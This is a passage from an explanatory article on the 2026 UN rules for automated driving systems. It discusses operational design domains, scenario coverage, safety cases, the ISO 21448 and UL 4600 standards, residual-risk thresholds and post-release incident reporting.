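3. For overtaking, the test team creates scenarios in which it varies the cyclist's speed, the width of the gap and the oncoming traffic. In some of them the cyclist swerves round a pothole.

The swerve doesn't come from the ODD. The UN texts include tables of some behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. These tables are useful for the same reason as Koopman and Fratrik's list and have the same limit.

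A debate in May 2026 showed how hard it is to decide where such a list should end. Sentient Futures, a group that campaigns for animals, proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), some experts questioned whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to consider the proposal further in July. The delivery van's developer has the same problem in practice, because the van should brake for a deer and ignore a wasp, and a definition that includes all animals doesn't distinguish between them.

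The European Commission addressed coverage in a proposal for the guidance. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, a developer can evaluate coverage by operational environment, behavioural competency, type of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road, and should consider how these depend on one another. According to a footnote, none of the four can robustly document coverage alone. Comparing them can expose omissions. A team that has driven all 48 combinations of the shuttle's attributes might find, on checking the rules of the road, that it has never tested whether the shuttle obeys a police officer. But comparing them won't reveal an event that is missing from all four.

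An authority can also run its own confirmatory tests, some of which can be simulations. The scenarios depend on the feature, its ODD and the claims in the manufacturer's safety case, and an assessor can choose conditions inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. Testing outside the ODD checks whether the vehicle detects that it has left, which tests inside can't do. For the shuttle, an assessor could put out temporary lane markings or start a sprinkler, but can only test conditions he or she has thought of.

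### WMG's objection

On 29 April 2026 WMG, the University of Warwick department where Khastgir worked on PAS 1883, proposed two changes to the draft guidance. The first was to a sentence about safety cases that referred to "no new behaviours or traffic flows". WMG wanted the sentence to mention traffic density and types of dynamic element, which an ODD contains. It also wanted to put traffic behaviour beside traffic laws. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, WMG's reason was that an ODD doesn't define traffic behaviour, so the original sentence was factually incorrect.

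This correction matters for the reply from a restricted domain. Suppose a manufacturer has validated a feature in one city and wants to use it in another. Both cities have minor roads, cyclists, light rain and medium traffic, so the two ODD descriptions match. But in the second city, drivers routinely turn left across oncoming traffic the moment the light changes. It would be wrong to conclude in the safety case that the matching ODDs rule out new behaviour. The manufacturer also has to study how people drive in the second city. AAMVA's summary, with its list of operational scenarios, could give the impression that the ODD covers such behaviour. WMG's correction agrees with ISO 34503, which assigns behaviour to scenarios.

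The second change replaced "parameters" with "attributes and their respective values" in a sentence about dependencies. In Khastgir's example, the top speed depends on whether it is raining. A developer could also make it depend on the amount of rain, with a lower limit above 2.5 mm/h than below. Recording only that speed depends on rainfall would omit the threshold and the two speed limits.

The guidance explains the regulations and adds no obligations. A July proposal replaced the word "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" in the passage on operation outside the ODD. The new wording seems better suited to sudden fog, since a vehicle caught in fog no longer meets the ODD conditions even though nobody has broken a rule.

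In September the working party reviewed a revised version of the whole document. It asked the secretariat to send it to the World Forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If both timetables hold, Regulation 185 will enter into force at least about six weeks before the forum can adopt the official explanation of it. Some countries had wanted to finish earlier, but others thought changing the timetable could disrupt their national consultations.

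### The evidence demanded beyond the ODD

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March that the regulations rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces his account.

The safety management system is the set of processes a company uses to find hazards, assign responsibility for them and control changes. Auditors examine it, and it has to cover the whole life of the ADS. It addresses unlisted situations indirectly. Auditors can ask about a specific situation, such as a dog on an invisible leash, only if they have already thought of it, but they can ask who receives a report of a near miss, how quickly that person can restrict the fleet, and whether anyone checks that the restriction worked.

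Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as the framework the manufacturer uses to show that it has defined safety objectives, identified and reduced hazards, and validated the system sufficiently. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A late amendment to the global text, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires the manufacturer to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. This is useful because a simulator contains only the kinds of object and behaviour that its programmers put into it, so a million simulated trips may include fewer new situations than a thousand real ones.

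After approval, manufacturers have to investigate what happens in operation, report safety-relevant occurrences to authorities and use what they learn to revise their account of the hazards. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, describes three layers of reporting in the January draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. Vehicles also have to store safety-relevant data.

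The rules address some of the situations that make a domain hard to close. An ADS must have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from what the texts call road safety agents, such as an order to pull over, give way or avoid a road. The UK proposed guidance under which these instructions might come through lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs. The manufacturer may meet the requirement by letting a person intervene remotely or letting the agent drive the vehicle. Yet the working group lists remote assistance and connectivity among the topics left for later versions. A manufacturer can therefore rely on remote help for one of the hardest tasks before the UN has common rules for how quickly that help must arrive when hundreds of cars need it at once.

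### Known and unknown scenarios

Two industry standards take a similar approach to the remainder. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera misses a cyclist against low sun. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The table applies this division to the town shuttle.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
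| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | a pedestrian waits at the kerb | low sun hides a cyclist from the camera |
| Unknown | a balloon hangs in a hedge | a dog strains against a leash too thin to see |

The examples in the bottom row could only be written in hindsight, since a scenario a developer can write down is no longer unknown. All four scenarios can occur inside the shuttle's ODD. The developer reduces the known hazards by improving the shuttle or narrowing the ODD, and searches for unknown ones by driving, simulating and analysing. Each discovery moves a scenario from the bottom row to the top. The search can't show that the unknown hazardous group is empty, so the standard requires evidence that the remaining risk from that group is acceptably low.

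UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases. Koopman was its principal author, and the third edition came out in 2023. It lists many topics for a safety case to address but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Developers who follow it should expect that their ODD description may be incomplete and look for surprises after release. One tool for this is the safety performance indicator, a measurement tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Suppose the shuttle's safety case includes the claim that it meets an object it can't classify less than once per 10,000 km. If the fleet's records show five such objects in 10,000 km, the developer learns that the claim is probably false, perhaps before anyone is hurt. This works only if the shuttle detects that it couldn't classify the object.

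The UN rules and both standards therefore use a restricted domain without requiring anyone to prove that it is finite. The ODD determines which competencies a vehicle needs, which scenarios belong in the tests, and which streets the data should come from. Anything the manufacturer hasn't found counts as residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures. The manufacturer has to keep that risk small and go on looking. This is a reasonable response to the open-world argument, because the developer no longer needs a complete list, only a defensible estimate of the harm from things that aren't on it.

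### Who decides how much risk may remain

The central requirement is that an ADS be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Regulation 157 models that driver for only three kinds of scenario. For driving in general, Consumer Reports objects that comparing an ADS with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria for evaluating the comparison.

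The phrase "unreasonable risk" leaves room for very different death rates. Suppose two manufacturers each run 4,000 vehicles that drive 100,000 km a year, or 400 million km per fleet. The first considers one death per 100 million km reasonable, and the second one death per billion km. At those rates, the first fleet would cause about four deaths a year and the second about one every two and a half years. Both manufacturers could present a well-organised safety case, supported by evidence, and conclude that no unreasonable risk remains.

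The industry's standards don't set the figure. The table of contents of ISO's draft technical specification on automated driving, DTS 5083, lists "Defining the risk acceptance criteria" as a step in the safety strategy, between defining the feature and defining its safety requirements. Changes to the UN guidance also give manufacturers discretion. For tests of the fallback response, the European Commission's proposal encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose, but removes an earlier reference to statistical methods for assessing sample size. Another Commission proposal does encourage manufacturers to use such methods when choosing how many people should take part in tests.

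Consumer Reports' strongest criticism concerns the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly acts after the vehicles are on the road. It warns that without independent evaluation of the safety case, the decision that an ADS is safe enough "rests solely with the manufacturer". AAMVA supports the safety-case approach but also wants independent third-party review and public summaries. It would like the rules to do more to ensure that vehicles operate only within their validated ODDs.

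Richard Damm, who chairs the working party behind the rules, told AFP that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety". The design of the rules supports that claim better than his assurance does. Authorities can audit the management system, evaluate the safety case and run their own tests. Countries in the 1958 agreement do this before they approve a vehicle, so the decision there doesn't rest solely with the manufacturer. There is also a good reason not to rely on a fixed test, because a manufacturer could tune its vehicle to pass a published list of scenarios, and passing would show little about scenarios left off the list. But without a common numerical limit, an authority has to judge each manufacturer's limit on its merits, and two authorities may judge differently.

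The ODD can affect how this risk is counted. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, SAE International proposed that, for in-service monitoring, a performance issue should count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one "within the declared ODD". Suppose a shuttle's ODD excludes fog, its monitor misses a bank of fog, and the shuttle hits a cyclist. Because the collision happened outside the declared ODD, it is unclear whether the weakness that caused it would count under this wording. The guidance has a separate heading for operation outside the ODD, which may cover the case. Koopman and Widen's definition of safety would clearly include it, because the definition covers any environment the vehicle encounters.

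### Learning after release

The authority relies most on the estimate of residual risk before the vehicle enters service, when the estimate is weakest. To support a limit of one death per 100 million km by driving alone, a manufacturer would need about 300 million km without a death. A fleet of 4,000 vehicles covers that distance in nine months of service, but the public is exposed to the risk during that time. Before release, the manufacturer has to make up for the missing distance in the safety case with simulation, engineering analysis and data on less serious events.

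A company with a small fleet is slow to learn about rare hazards. Suppose one kind of hazardous event occurs on average once per 100 million km. A company whose 100 vehicles together drive 10 million km a year has about a 10 per cent chance of meeting it in a given year. Among ten such companies, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. If only the company that meets it and its national authority learn of the event, the other nine remain as unprepared as before. This is an argument for AAMVA's proposal for a central international database of safety-relevant incidents, including those in which vehicles operate outside their ODD.

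Pooled reports also need context. Consumer Reports wants American reports to state whether the ADS was outside its ODD, whether remote assistance was involved, and how many miles the fleet drove with the system engaged. This would help a regulator distinguish a fleet that often fails to recognize the boundary of its ODD from one that has trouble inside it, since the two problems need different remedies.

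The UN will take longer to revise its rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request to authorise at least two rounds of amendments to the new regulations, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. Topics left for these amendments include the ODD taxonomy and remote assistance.
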